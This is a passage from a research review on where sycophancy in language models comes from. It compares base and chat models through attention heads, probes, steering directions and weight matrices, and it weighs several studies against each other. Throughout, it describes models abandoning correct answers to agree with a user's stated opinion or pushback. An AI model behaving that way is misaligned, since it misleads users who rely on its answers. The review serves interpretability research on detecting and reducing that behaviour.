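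An opinion head seems to carry a pointer that later layers use to look up the user's answer. Chen and colleagues took each head's output from one trivia question and inserted it into the run for an unrelated one. Answer-retrieval heads made the model considerably more likely to give the first question's wrong answer, while opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect. If opinion heads mostly carry something like "the option that was named", their output makes sense only within its own prompt. A steering vector averaged over many prompts would probably lose such a pointer, even if it retains information about agreement in general.

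### Pushback depends on other heads

Users often express doubt without proposing an answer, so Chen and colleagues compared a user who says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" with one who rejects the answer and names another. The correlation between the early heads' effects in the two cases was only 0.27, and four of the top ten heads were the same in both cases.

Some heads worked against the switch when the user named an answer but contributed to it when the user only expressed doubt. Probes recovered the model's original, correct answer from several of these heads after the pushback. Restoring these heads' outputs from before the pushback made the model more likely to keep that answer, so Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress the correct answer rather than support it.

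Mistral also used largely different heads for pushback. Gemma gave way to pushback on only 0.8% of questions, which left 12 examples, too few to analyse. Chen and colleagues did not look for the pushback heads in a base model, though Yao and colleagues attribute this kind of yielding to post-training, based on behavioural tests.

### The same heads before post-training

Chen and colleagues compared the heads of Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version on the questions that passed the same selection in both.

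| | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (answer retrieval) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between base and chat effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of chat effects against base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Mean effect of the ten strongest heads, chat model | 0.116 | 0.118 |
| Mean effect of the same heads, base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |

Post-training left answer retrieval almost unchanged. The slope of 1.01 means that each late head has about the same effect in the chat model as in the base model. The early heads are also mostly the same in both models, but the chat model's ten strongest have more than twice the effect they had before post-training. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies a mechanism already present in the base model.

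The late heads serve as a control. Both groups of heads went through the same procedure, so a general difference in how the two networks respond to patching should have shown up in both groups.

Choosing the ten heads that are strongest in the chat model exaggerates the contrast, because some of them will owe their place to chance or to the particular questions. The slope and the correlation offer a check that doesn't depend on this choice. In an ordinary least-squares fit,

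slope = r × (spread of chat effects / spread of base effects)

so the ratio of the spreads is 1.33/0.68, or about 2.0, for the early heads and 1.01/0.96, or about 1.05, for the late ones. The early heads' effects vary about twice as much in the chat model, which supports a real increase. The same figures also show some reorganization. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in the chat model's effects that the base model's effects account for, which is 46% for the early heads and 92% for the late ones. Some early heads may have gained or lost this job in post-training.

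The normalized logit difference measures a head's effect as a fraction of the opinion's total effect, so a higher value in the chat model doesn't necessarily mean a larger absolute effect. For example, the opinion might lower Δ, the logit of the correct answer minus that of the user's answer, by 6 in the chat model and by 12 in the base model. A typical top head would then account for 0.116 × 6 ≈ 0.7 in the chat model and 0.051 × 12 ≈ 0.6 in the base model, which are nearly equal. In that case, the chat model would rely more on these heads and less on other routes, but the heads' absolute effect would be about the same. Whether "amplifying" is the right word depends on how large the total effect was in each model.

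The comparison also covers only one pair of models. Chen and colleagues repeated their main analysis on Mistral and Gemma but did not compare either with its base model. Those comparisons would be harder tests of this view, because the opinion is spread over more heads in both models.

### The pronoun problem

A base model's prompt has no fixed user, so the "I" in "I believe the answer is (B)" may well be the person who goes on to write the answer. In that case, (B) is a good prediction of what that person will write, and predicting it involves no deference to anyone.

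Chen and colleagues' bare assertion, "The answer is (B).", avoids this ambiguity but also removes the user from the base model's prompt. The prompt now has a claim with no speaker immediately before the words "The answer is (". B is a good prediction for the next token, because answers stated in textbooks and answer keys are usually right, and a text that gives the answer as B and then begins the same sentence again nearly always repeats B.

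The comparison shows that the base model has heads that carry an asserted answer forward, and that the chat model uses many of the same heads when a user asserts something. It doesn't show that the base model represents anyone's opinion as an opinion. Chen and colleagues ran the tests that ruled out copying on chat models, so those tests don't settle the question for the base model. Seven of the top ten heads are shared, which is some reassurance, but a head can keep its rank while doing something different.

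If the base model's heads do respond to any assertion, sycophancy seems to have a fairly ordinary origin. Predicting text requires using what the text says, and post-training may have directed this ability towards whatever the user says. But every base checkpoint that Yao and colleagues tested gave some sources more weight than others, and post-training widened these differences while largely preserving the sources' ranking. They also ran every checkpoint with and without the chat format and found that the format neither created nor removed the behaviour, so the format is a less likely explanation for Chen and colleagues' result.

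Wang and colleagues provide some direct evidence about pronouns. They gave seven models MMLU questions along with a wrong opinion, held either by the writer ("I believe") or by a third person ("they believe"). Three of the models, Pythia, OPT and Falcon, are base models. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong answer when the opinion holder was described as an expert. The last column, calculated from the same figures, shows how often the model was right when it did not follow the first-person opinion.

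| Model | Followed "I believe" | Followed "they believe" | Right when not following "I believe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B (base) | 58.5% | 47.9% | 32% |
| OPT 6.7B (base) | 64.3% | 42.7% | 34% |
| Falcon 7B (base) | 88.1% | 70.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (chat) | 39.5% | 34.1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (chat) | 45.8% | 35.3% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B (chat) | 61.9% | 45.5% | 74% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B (chat) | 77.8% | 60.6% | 69% |

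All seven models followed the first-person opinion more often, and the gap was at least as wide in the base models as in most of the chat models. Sensitivity to grammatical person therefore doesn't require post-training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models treat "I" as a direct appeal from the user. That is plausible for the chat models, but the base models may only be continuing the text in the voice of the person who said "I".

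The last column gives another reason for caution. When the base models didn't follow the opinion, they were right a third of the time, the same as guessing among the three remaining choices. These models adopted the opinion on questions they couldn't answer, so they had no knowledge for it to override. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, selected questions that both of their models could answer.

### Recognizing that somebody is being addressed

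*No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a base model registers that a text is addressed to someone, and whether this is related to sycophancy. It compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The base models identified whom the next speaker in a group conversation was addressing about as well as the chat models did.

They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that distinguish text with an addressee from text without one. They found one feature by comparing instructions to reply to somebody with instructions to continue a text, and another by comparing the same content in the first and third person. Altering the weights so that the network could no longer write along these features' directions made most of the models, including the base models, worse at identifying addressees, so the base models already have and use such features.

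However, steering with the features changed sycophancy consistently only after post-training. Across several benchmarks, Sun and colleagues found a statistically significant change in the intended direction in 58 of 60 comparisons for the Gemma chat model and 54 of 60 for the Llama chat model. For the base models, the counts were 0 of 32 for Gemma and 4 of 32 for Llama.

Part of this gap could arise because a base model doesn't write proper replies for a benchmark to score. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem with a simpler test. They took one feature from each base model, added it to both the base and chat models, and measured the logits of a one-word verdict on forum posts by people whom others had judged to be in the wrong. The feature moved the Llama chat model towards siding with the poster by 1.28 logits, and the base model by 0.10. For Gemma, the figures were 1.74 and less than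 0.001.

These results support Chen and colleagues' view that the base model already has the relevant parts, but they suggest a larger role for post-training. Before post-training, the opinion heads had close to half the effect they had afterward, while the addressee features had almost no effect on agreement. Both findings could be true if a base model readily adopts an assertion but has no particular tendency to please the person who makes it.

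Sun and colleagues also post-trained Gemma base models on conversations that labelled the human speaker "John" instead of "user". The resulting models were about as sycophantic towards five other names as towards John. Post-training therefore seems to tie sycophancy to the role of the person addressed, whatever the label, and a base model's prompt has no such fixed role.

### Probes for what somebody believes

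Whether a base model could represent a user's opinion as somebody's belief depends partly on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others think. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used short stories in which a character may miss an important event. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk, either with Noor watching or without her noticing. The model receives the story followed by a statement about what the pitcher contains. Probes on individual heads then predict whether the statement is true and whether Noor would believe it.

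Many heads carried information about the truth, and a small group in the middle layers predicted Noor's view with over 80% accuracy. Adding a direction for false statements that the character believes raised Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 33% to 66%, while a random direction left it at 33%. The network can therefore use this information, at least when the direction is added. But Zhu and colleagues studied only chat models, and Noor is a character in a story who never speaks to the model.

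In *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) trained probes on base and fine-tuned Llama-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted other people's beliefs more accurately in larger models and in fine-tuned ones. The improvement with fine-tuning matches the idea that post-training strengthens something already present. But accuracy also varied with the wording of the prompt, so some of the improvement may reflect which prompts suit which models. In a later version of the study, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, they added control tasks and concluded that the representations are not just a by-product of spurious correlations.

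Behavioural tests also suggest that base models can follow a character's beliefs. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that larger OLMo 2 base models are more accurate on false-belief stories. Like the probing studies, this concerns characters in a narrative.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment closest to a test of user opinion, though its purpose was to check whether methods that look for a model's knowledge without labelled examples really find knowledge. The experiment gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model, film reviews followed by a sentence saying that Alice thinks the review is positive or negative, chosen at random. Each text appeared twice, once ending in "positive" and once in "negative", and the methods looked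 for the most prominent division in the activations. They found Alice's opinion and missed whether the review itself was positive or negative.

A stated opinion can dominate a base model's activations, even when it has nothing to do with the facts. In T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, Alice had to repeat her view several times before the effect was equally clear. This counts against the idea that post-training always makes opinions more prominent, although the two models also differ in many other ways.

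Farquhar and colleagues warn against concluding that the network tracks what Alice believes, because the feature may record only whether the word in her sentence matches the word at the end of the text. When they replaced her opinion with a random final word, either "Banana" or "Shed", the methods detected that word just as readily, so a feature's prominence alone doesn't show that it represents a belief. An opinion in the style of Chen and colleagues' description test, with no words in common with the answer, would rule out word matching. If a base model's early heads still carried the opinion when the text attributed it to a named speaker, and carried it differently when the text attributed it to nobody, that would be much better evidence that they carry an opinion.

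## The view that post-training largely builds the direction

Chen and colleagues describe post-training as strengthening heads that the base model already had. Gupta and colleagues, in a July 2026 study, give post-training a larger role. In their account, a base model represents a misleading cue only weakly, and post-training turns that weak representation into a direction that changes the model's answers. They compared five base models with their chat versions: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

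### Seven misleading cues

The prompts come from an existing benchmark of cues that push a model towards a wrong answer. Only one of the seven kinds of cue is a user's opinion, such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer". Another is a fake earlier turn in which the assistant has already chosen the wrong letter. Two more are an irrelevant argument for a wrong answer and a true but irrelevant fact that points towards one. The remaining three use misleading worked examples, some with wrong labels and some with an accidental pattern that goes with one letter.

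Each prompt with a cue is paired with the same prompt without it. Gupta and colleagues ask for a single letter and take the letter with the highest logit as the answer. They count a pair as flipped if adding the cue changes the model's answer from the right one to the cue's wrong one, and as resisted if the model is right both times. They drop pairs where the model was wrong without the cue. The direction for one cue and one dataset is the difference of means between flipped and resisted prompts, scaled to length 1. It is computed from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt with the cue, with all layers concatenated, so for Llama it has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries. Because both groups of prompts contain the cue, the subtraction removes most of what the cue's presence contributes and leaves whatever distinguishes giving in from resisting.

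In the chat models, this works well for a user's suggestion, with the direction reaching an AUROC of 0.76 (Mistral) to 0.88 (OLMo-2) on the dataset left out. The suggested and correct letters are unevenly distributed, so a direction could do well just by tracking a letter. To check, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the directions for all the cues from sets with balanced letters. The average AUROC changed by no more than 0.041 in any family, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

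The signal is clearest between 55% and 74% of the way through each chat model. In Llama it peaks at layer 17, where Chen and colleagues also saw the model start to retrieve its answer. This suggests that the direction has more to do with the model settling on an answer than with the user's opinion reaching the last token a few layers earlier. Gupta and colleagues describe their measurements as capturing the state in which the model decides on its answer, not the computation at earlier tokens.

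### How often the base models flip

The behavioural difference is very large in four of the five families. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published counts, give flips as a share of the pairs the model either flipped on or resisted.

| Family | Flips, base | Flips, chat | Base flips as share of chat flips | Flip rate, base | Flip rate, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 5,953 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 46.9% |
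| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 5,222 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 5,626 | 1.7% | 6.6% | 49.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | 7,146 | 3.9% | 7.6% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | 3,677 | 152% | 54.4% | 23.6% |

Gupta and colleagues emphasize the raw counts of flips, which exaggerate the difference between base and chat models. The base models got far fewer questions right without the cue, so they had fewer correct answers to flip. Mistral's base model had 1,437 correct answers and its chat version had 11,290. The base model made only 1.7% as many flips as the chat model, but its flip rate was about 13% of the chat model's. The gap is still wide after this correction. It is also wide for the user's suggestion alone, where the four base models flip at rates between 0.5% and 8.4% and their chat versions at rates between 14% and 43%.

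These figures differ from those of Wang and colleagues, whose three base models followed a user's wrong answer on most questions. Those models mostly couldn't answer the questions correctly on their own, and Gupta and colleagues exclude such questions. The two results are compatible if a base model rarely gives up an answer it can produce itself but readily takes one from the text otherwise.

A flip is also a demanding criterion, because the wrong letter must overtake the correct one. Suppose a suggestion raises the wrong letter's probability in a base model from 5% to 40%, while the correct letter falls from 80% to 45%. The pair counts as resisted despite this large effect. The prompts also end with an instruction to give only a letter, which a chat model has learned to obey and a base model has not, though Yao and colleagues found that the chat format by itself neither creates nor removes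 yielding. The near absence of flips is specific to this kind of test, since audits of free-form replies, such as *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), give base models high scores on some measures of sycophancy.

### The exception of Qwen2.5-7B

Qwen's base model flips more often than its chat version. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the base model may have absorbed a chat model's habits before it had any post-training of its own. According to Qwen's developers, they used chat models from the previous generation to filter and balance the pretraining data, and two of those models also wrote some synthetic text for it. Gupta and colleagues say their comparison cannot test this conjecture.

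If the conjecture is right, Qwen is a poor example of a base model and provides little evidence against the view that post-training largely builds the direction. It would also mean that pretraining on text written by chat models blurs the distinction between base and chat models.

The breakdown by cue suggests a simpler explanation for part of the result. More than a third of the base model's flips (2,091 of 5,580) come from the fake earlier turn, in which the assistant has already given the wrong letter. Qwen's base model repeats that letter in 95% of the cases where it either flips or resists. Base models learn to continue a text consistently, so this may have nothing to do with deference, although the other four base models hardly ever repeated the letter. Another fifth of the flips come from the irrelevant arguments.

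The user's suggestion accounts for only 457 of the flips. Qwen is still an exception when only these are counted, with a flip rate of 25% in the base model and 13% in the chat model. Post-training appears to have made Qwen about half as likely to flip in response to a user's suggestion.

### Looking for the chat model's flips in the base model

A base model that flips 11 times offers almost nothing from which to compute a direction. Gupta and colleagues get around this with a method they call the base-probe, which borrows the chat model's record of flips:

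1. Run the chat model on every pair of prompts and label each pair as flipped or resisted.
2. Feed the prompts with the cue to the base model and record its activations, ignoring its answers.
3. Sort those activations by the chat model's labels, leave out one dataset, and take the difference of means on the rest.
4. Project the activations from the left-out dataset onto that direction and calculate the AUROC.
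5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the same questions with the cue removed, keeping the labels from step 1.

Step 5 controls for question difficulty, so the gap between the two AUROCs measures what the cue adds. For example, if the AUROC were 0.60 on prompts with the cue and 0.56 on prompts without it, the gap would be 0.04, and most of the probe's success would come from the questions.

The gaps, averaged over the cues, range from +0.01 to +0.09 in the four families other than Qwen. They are statistically significant in Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2, but not in Mistral. The averages hide a large difference between the cues, which the AUROCs for these families show.

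| Cue | Chat model | Base model | Base model without the cue | Gap in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggested answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 | +0.17 |
| Irrelevant argument | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.54 | +0.05 |
| Accidental pattern in examples | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.48 | +0.04 |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54 | +0.03 |
| Wrong labels in examples | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.50 | +0.02 |
| Fake earlier answer | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53 | −0.02 |

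The table omits the seventh cue, a misleading pattern of hindsight in the examples, because it comes from a single dataset and so leaves nothing to hold out. (The gaps come from unrounded figures, which is why 0.70 and 0.54 give 0.17.)

Only the user's suggestion leaves a clear trace in the base models. Gupta and colleagues suggest that pretraining lets a model register an explicit cue, and that post-training amplifies and reorganizes the influence of such cues on the answer. For user stance, this is close to Chen and colleagues' conclusion.

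### The chat model and the base model on one baseline

Gupta and colleagues put the amplification at three to five times. They get this figure by comparing the base models' gaps with the chat models' margins over random directions, which are between 0.20 and 0.31 AUROC. But the two numbers have different baselines, because they subtract everything the question alone can predict in the base models and only chance in the chat models.

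For the user's suggestion, measuring both models from the same baseline changes the result considerably. The chat model's AUROC of 0.83 is 0.33 above chance and the base model's 0.70 is 0.20 above, so the chat model's lift is about 1.7 times the base model's. AUROC is not an evenly spaced scale, so the lifts can also be compared in standard deviations. If the scores of the flipped and resisted prompts follow bell curves of equal width, their averages are 1.35 standard deviations apart in the chat model and 0.74 apart in the base model, a ratio of about 1.8.

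The better baseline is the control without the cue, but neither the paper's main text nor its appendix reports a probe of the chat models' activations on prompts without the cue. The appendix does include the letter-balancing test on chat models. The paper also reports that steering leaves 94–98% of the chat models' answers to cue-free prompts correct, but this measures the side effects of steering, not how well those prompts predict the flips.

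Let c be the missing AUROC. The chat model's gap is then 0.83 − c, against 0.17 in the base model. If c were 0.54, as in the base models, the gap would be 0.29 and the ratio 1.7. But c is probably higher, because a chat model's activations on the plain question are likely to reflect its confidence in its answer, which should predict its own flips better than another network's activations do. If c were 0.66, the gap would be 0.17 and there would be no amplification. A threefold increase would require a gap of 0.51 and therefore a c of 0.32, far below chance. Even if the questions predicted nothing and c were 0.50, the ratio would be just under 2.

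So the figure of three to five times cannot be right for a user's suggested answer, though it describes the average reasonably well. Across the six cues in the table, the mean lift above chance is about 0.25 in the chat models and 0.07 in the base models, a ratio of about 3.6. Most of that gap comes from the five cues that aren't opinions, where the base models are barely above guessing. The evidence that post-training builds the direction is therefore good for fake earlier answers and misleading examples, and weakest for the one cue in which a user states a view.

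### Whether the base-probe could detect a user's opinion

The base-probe tests whether a base model's activations differ between prompts where the chat model flipped and prompts where it resisted, not whether the base model represents what the user thinks. All of these prompts contain a suggested answer, so the probe could score 0.5 even if the activations recorded that answer perfectly on every prompt.

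The probe measures whether the base model's activations predict which questions the chat model will give in on. They predict this better when the suggestion is in the prompt, with a gap of 0.17. Perhaps the suggestion makes a plausible wrong answer more prominent in the base model, and the chat model tends to give in when the wrong answer is plausible. That continuity between the two models would concern which questions are vulnerable, not how the network represents a person's view.

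The Qwen results show that the base-probe can miss a direction that affects a base model's answers. Qwen's base model flips thousands of times, so Gupta and colleagues could compute a direction from its own flips. Subtracting that direction corrected 5.5% of those flips, 7.4 times as many as subtracting a random direction did. Yet the base-probe, which uses the chat model's labels, gives Qwen a gap of −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. The most likely reason is that the two Qwen models give in on different questions. A gap near zero in another family could likewise coexist with such a direction in the base model, although the direction could affect far fewer answers because those families have so few flips.

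A fairer test would hold the question fixed and vary the opinion. *THESIS-MoE* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy, defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by a user's stated belief. It presents each multiple-choice question once with the belief and once with it neutralized. It then constructs a belief direction from activations on a second set of prompts, which also supply an answer that agrees with or opposes the belief. The same contrasts in a base model would show what the belief adds to the activations, whether or not any model changes its answer. A stricter version would keep an opinion in every prompt and change only which answer the user favours. It would also need Chen and colleagues' paraphrased opinions, because a probe could otherwise succeed by recognizing the answer letter.

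### What the low cosines mean

Gupta and colleagues also say that post-training "reorients" the direction. The base and chat models' directions have an average cosine of 0.04 to 0.10, except in Qwen, where it is 0.19. Two random directions with 131,072 entries would typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so the base and chat directions have some resemblance. Comparing directions within the Llama chat model is more informative. Directions for the same cue from different datasets have an average cosine of 0.47 there, while directions for different cues average 0.07. By this measure, the base and chat directions for a cue are about as far apart as the directions for two different cues in one model.

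However, noise alone can produce low cosines. Each difference of means is partly signal and partly the accident of which prompts fell into which group, and the base model's signal is weak. If r is the cosine between two independent estimates of the same direction in one model, then

expected cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_base × r_chat)

r_chat is 0.47. If r_base were, say, 0.05, two identical directions would have a measured cosine of about 0.15. Gupta and colleagues don't report r_base, so nobody can tell how much of the measured distance between the models is real.

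Gupta and colleagues' steering results also show that directions with a low cosine similarity can have a shared effect. Most of the Llama chat model's directions for different cues are far from parallel, yet subtracting the direction for one cue corrected 21.9% of the flips caused by another. That is three-quarters of the 29.2% corrected by the other cue's own direction, while a random direction corrected 0.8%. The base model's directions might also have an effect in the chat model, but Gupta and colleagues report no experiment that moved a direction from one model to the other. Panickssery's and Moskvoretskii's groups both got some effect from such transfers, so the claim of reorientation can't count against inheritance until someone runs that test on these models.

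### The change at supervised fine-tuning

Better evidence that post-training plays a large role comes from OLMo-2, whose developers released the base model and the models after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Gupta and colleagues computed directions at each stage from that stage's own flips, so this test doesn't depend on labels from another stage.

Nearly all of the change happens at SFT. Of the questions each model answered correctly without the cue, the base model flipped on 5.3% and the SFT model on 57.7%. (The base figure is lower than the 7.6% in the table above because it also counts questions on which the cue led to some third answer.) The SFT model's directions reach an average AUROC of 0.755 on left-out datasets, nearly the same as the final model's 0.759. Their average cosine with the final directions is 0.83, which is very high compared with 0.47 for the same cue across datasets in Llama.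 In this lineage, DPO and RLVR changed the directions little after SFT.

This counts against the common suspicion that preference training causes sycophancy, because SFT comes before it. An older study, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), also counts against it. The study compared Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM, on questions without a correct answer, such as political ones. Instruction tuning significantly increased how often every model repeated the user's view. The study suggests that the training examples never taught the models to distinguish a user's opinions from the user's instructions. But agreement also rose with size among the PaLM models without instruction tuning, so pretraining contributed too.

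The OLMo-2 result shows when the behaviour appears, but not where its components come from. SFT might build a new direction, or it might teach the network to act as an assistant, so that a direction from pretraining starts to affect the answers. Both would produce a sudden rise in flips and leave the SFT and final models with similar directions. Distinguishing them requires comparing the base and SFT models using a more reliable measure than the cosine between noisy directions. The result also comes from a single model lineage, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

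### Sycophancy or a general use of context

If the change happens during SFT, it may not be specific to sycophancy. Instruction tuning teaches a network to act on what its prompt contains, so the tuned network will also act on misleading material.

Gupta and colleagues reply that only the user's suggestion resembles an instruction, while the difference between base and chat models appears for all the cues. This addresses the worry that the model obeys the suggestion as if it were a command. As they concede, it doesn't address a general increase in reliance on context, which could cover arguments, examples and earlier turns. They also built one pooled direction from several cues and tested it on a cue they had left out. In both Llama and Qwen, the left-out cue's own direction always did better. So a single direction for following context isn't enough, although steering with another cue's direction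 suggests that the directions might still share much of their mechanism.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds this kind of overlap in the weights. It selects 1,000 weights whose removal suppresses sycophancy, then repeats the selection for the model's tendency to update on claims from reliable sources. About a third of the weights appear in both sets. Repeating the selection for sycophancy with new random examples reproduces 70–85% of the original set, which is the most overlap one could expect, and a selection based on recalling facts overlaps far less. A substantial part of what makes these models yield to users therefore also makes them learn from good evidence in the prompt. Post-training could have increased sycophancy largely by increasing that useful ability.

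### Sycophancy in a single weight matrix

*Belief Without Justification* (Noël, ICML 2026 workshop) presents a more radical version of this view. It traces sycophancy to a single weight matrix and describes the behavior as a conflict between truthfulness and compliance that instruction tuning imposes on the same weights.

Besides attention heads, each layer of a network has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the vector at each token separately through large weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which turns one input direction into one output direction with a strength called its singular value. The dominant singular subspace consists of the strongest parts. For a matrix that turns (a, b) into (4a, b), the strongest part multiplies a by 4. Compressing that part by half gives a matrix that turns (a, b) into (2a, b).

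Noël found that compressing the dominant part of one MLP matrix reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points in ten of eleven chat models, which came from six families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. Stronger compression had a larger effect. Amplifying the same part raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts. The companion paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, adds that the right layer can be found from the weights alone, without any examples of sycophancy, and that aggressive compression also affects the model's other capabilities.

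These effects are large for such a small intervention. But all eleven models had already been instruction-tuned, and neither paper's abstract mentions a base model. The experiments therefore support the claim about where sycophancy can be altered, but not the claim that instruction tuning put it there. There is some reason to think it was there already, since post-training usually changes a network's weights only slightly, and the strongest part of a large matrix is the part a slight change is least likely to have created. Because the method needs no data to find its target, it would be easy to decompose the same matrix in the base model and check whether its dominant directions match.

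The location is also in dispute. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained probes throughout a model to detect when it was abandoning a correct answer. The probes could also read the signal in the residual stream and the MLPs, but steering worked best in a small number of attention heads in the middle layers. This agrees with Chen and colleagues, who traced the opinion through attention heads. Attention heads and MLPs could both matter, since only attention can move the user's opinion from earlier in the prompt to the last token, and an MLP in a later layer could then act on it.

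Mistral-7B was the exception among Noël's eleven models. Its singular values had already indicated that compliance was spread across many parts of the matrix, and compressing the dominant part failed. Gupta and colleagues also got their weakest chat-model probes in the Mistral family and found no significant trace in its base model. Chen and colleagues found that the opinion was spread over more heads in Mistral than in Llama. If a network distributes sycophancy this way, a method that looks for a single direction will tend to underestimate it, both before and after post-training.

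## The view that yielding to an opinion and yielding to pushback have different origins

Yao and colleagues argued in October 2026 that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with separate origins. If they are right, much of this dispute would be resolved. In their account, a base model already gives weight to a claim in its prompt, and post-training only rescales that weight. They think the tendency to drop an answer when the user objects is new in the chat model.

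The evidence for this view is mostly behavioural. Yao and colleagues measured the answers of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral lineages, and did not examine their activations. (Tülu-3 is a second chat model made from the Llama-3.1-8B base, with its SFT and DPO stages published.)

### Push and firmness

Yao and colleagues give a model each multiple-choice question twice, once alone and once below a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Both prompts end in "Answer:", where they read off the probability of each letter. The gap is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one:

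gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The gap on the plain question is the model's firmness. The push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

push = gap on the plain question − gap with the suggestion

An answer can flip to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the firmness. In the earlier example, a suggestion raises the wrong letter from 5% to 40% and lowers the correct one from 80% to 45%. The gap falls from ln(80/5) = 2.77 to ln(45/40) = 0.12, so the push is 2.65, slightly less than the firmness of 2.77, and the answer doesn't flip.

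Post-training makes models much firmer. It increases the top-ranked letter's median lead over the second by a factor of two to twenty, depending on the lineage and dataset, while MMLU accuracy changes by only a few points. Size has much less effect. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 base model has a lead of 3.5 logits in plain text, compared with 5.0 for the 8-billion-parameter chat model.

This is why counting changed answers can make post-training seem to eliminate a model's susceptibility to suggestions. A base model with a lead of 2 may flip under a push of 3. If post-training raises the lead to 8 and the push to 5, the answer stays the same even though the suggestion has more influence than before. Yao and colleagues found that the firmer chat models flipped less often than their base models when the suggestion came before the question, although the push was no smaller. The larger leads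 also make a chat model's wrong answers harder to correct. To control for these differences, Yao and colleagues sort the questions each model gets right into fifths by firmness and compare models at equal firmness.

Yao and colleagues believe that this distinction reconciles their results with those of Gupta and colleagues, but it does so only in part, because the two studies' flip counts conflict. Gupta and colleagues found that post-training increased flips in four of five model families. The studies agree reasonably well about chat models, which follow a user's suggestion on 12–52% of the questions they know in one study and 13–43% in the other. They disagree about base models, and the prompts are a likely cause. Mistral's base model answered 58% of MMLU questions correctly in Yao and colleagues' study, the same as its chat version. With Gupta and colleagues' prompts, it answered only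 about an eighth as many questions correctly as the chat version did. The datasets also differ, but a gap that large suggests that those prompts often failed to draw out answers the base model could have given.

### How base models rank sources

Yao and colleagues wrote 40 kinds of suggestion that name an answer, varying who makes the claim, how reliable that person is and how strongly they put it. The speaker might be the user, a professor in the field or a stranger. They rank the suggestions by how much they sway the model, on average, on questions it answers correctly, and call this ranking the model's ladder.

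Yao and colleagues checked ten comparisons that summarize the ladder of suggestions, using four datasets and five pairs of base and released models. For example, a professor's statement has a larger push than one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and a user's insistence has a larger push than a user's hesitant guess. The direction was the same before and after post-training in 196 of the 200 cases. In the base models, the pushes of the strongest and weakest suggestions differ by only a logit or two. Post-training widens that range several-fold in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but leaves it about the same in the models made from Llama-3.1.

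The result is strong evidence that post-training doesn't create sensitivity to a stated claim, but weaker evidence that base models judge credibility, because only one of the ten comparisons sets a reliable source against an unreliable one. Most of the others concern how strongly the claim is worded or whether anyone endorses the answer. In the base models, a claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong has about as much influence as the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing. Only post-trained models give the stranger's claim less weight than that sentence.

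That neutral sentence also has a surprisingly large effect, between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement across the models. A good part of a stated opinion's effect on a base model may therefore come from a simple tendency to favour any option the prompt has named. The user's own opinion adds about a logit to this in the base models, so they do respond to an opinion as such, but much less than the total effect suggests.

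The user's place in the ranking also varies with the prompt format and the model. The OLMo-2 base model gave the user's opinion more weight than the professor's in plain text, but less when Yao and colleagues labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". Among the Llama-3.1 base models, the user's advantage over the professor shrank from 0.75 logits at 8 billion parameters to 0.13 at 70 billion. Among the Qwen2.5 base models, the advantage reversed as model size increased.

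### Both kinds of model in both formats

Yao and colleagues controlled for the conversation format by running every model with and without it, using the format of the chat counterpart for each base model. The chat format changed the base models' median lead by less than half a logit, except in Llama-3.1, where the lead fell by up to 1.3 logits. It changed the effect of any one suggestion by at most 1.3 logits. Every chat model still responded to suggestions in plain text. Most of the chat models were about as firm in either format, so their extra firmness comes from the weights. Qwen2.5 and Mistral are partial exceptions. The Mistral chat model's lead rose from 5–8 logits in plain text to 14–16 in the chat format.

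However, the format still has some effect on the details. A change of 1.3 logits is large compared with a ladder that spans only one or two logits. The order of the suggestions stayed close to the original in three of the base models, with rank correlations above 0.78, but the correlations for Qwen2.5's base model were only 0.55 to 0.62. The format could therefore account for some of the smaller shifts in Chen and colleagues' comparison of attention heads.

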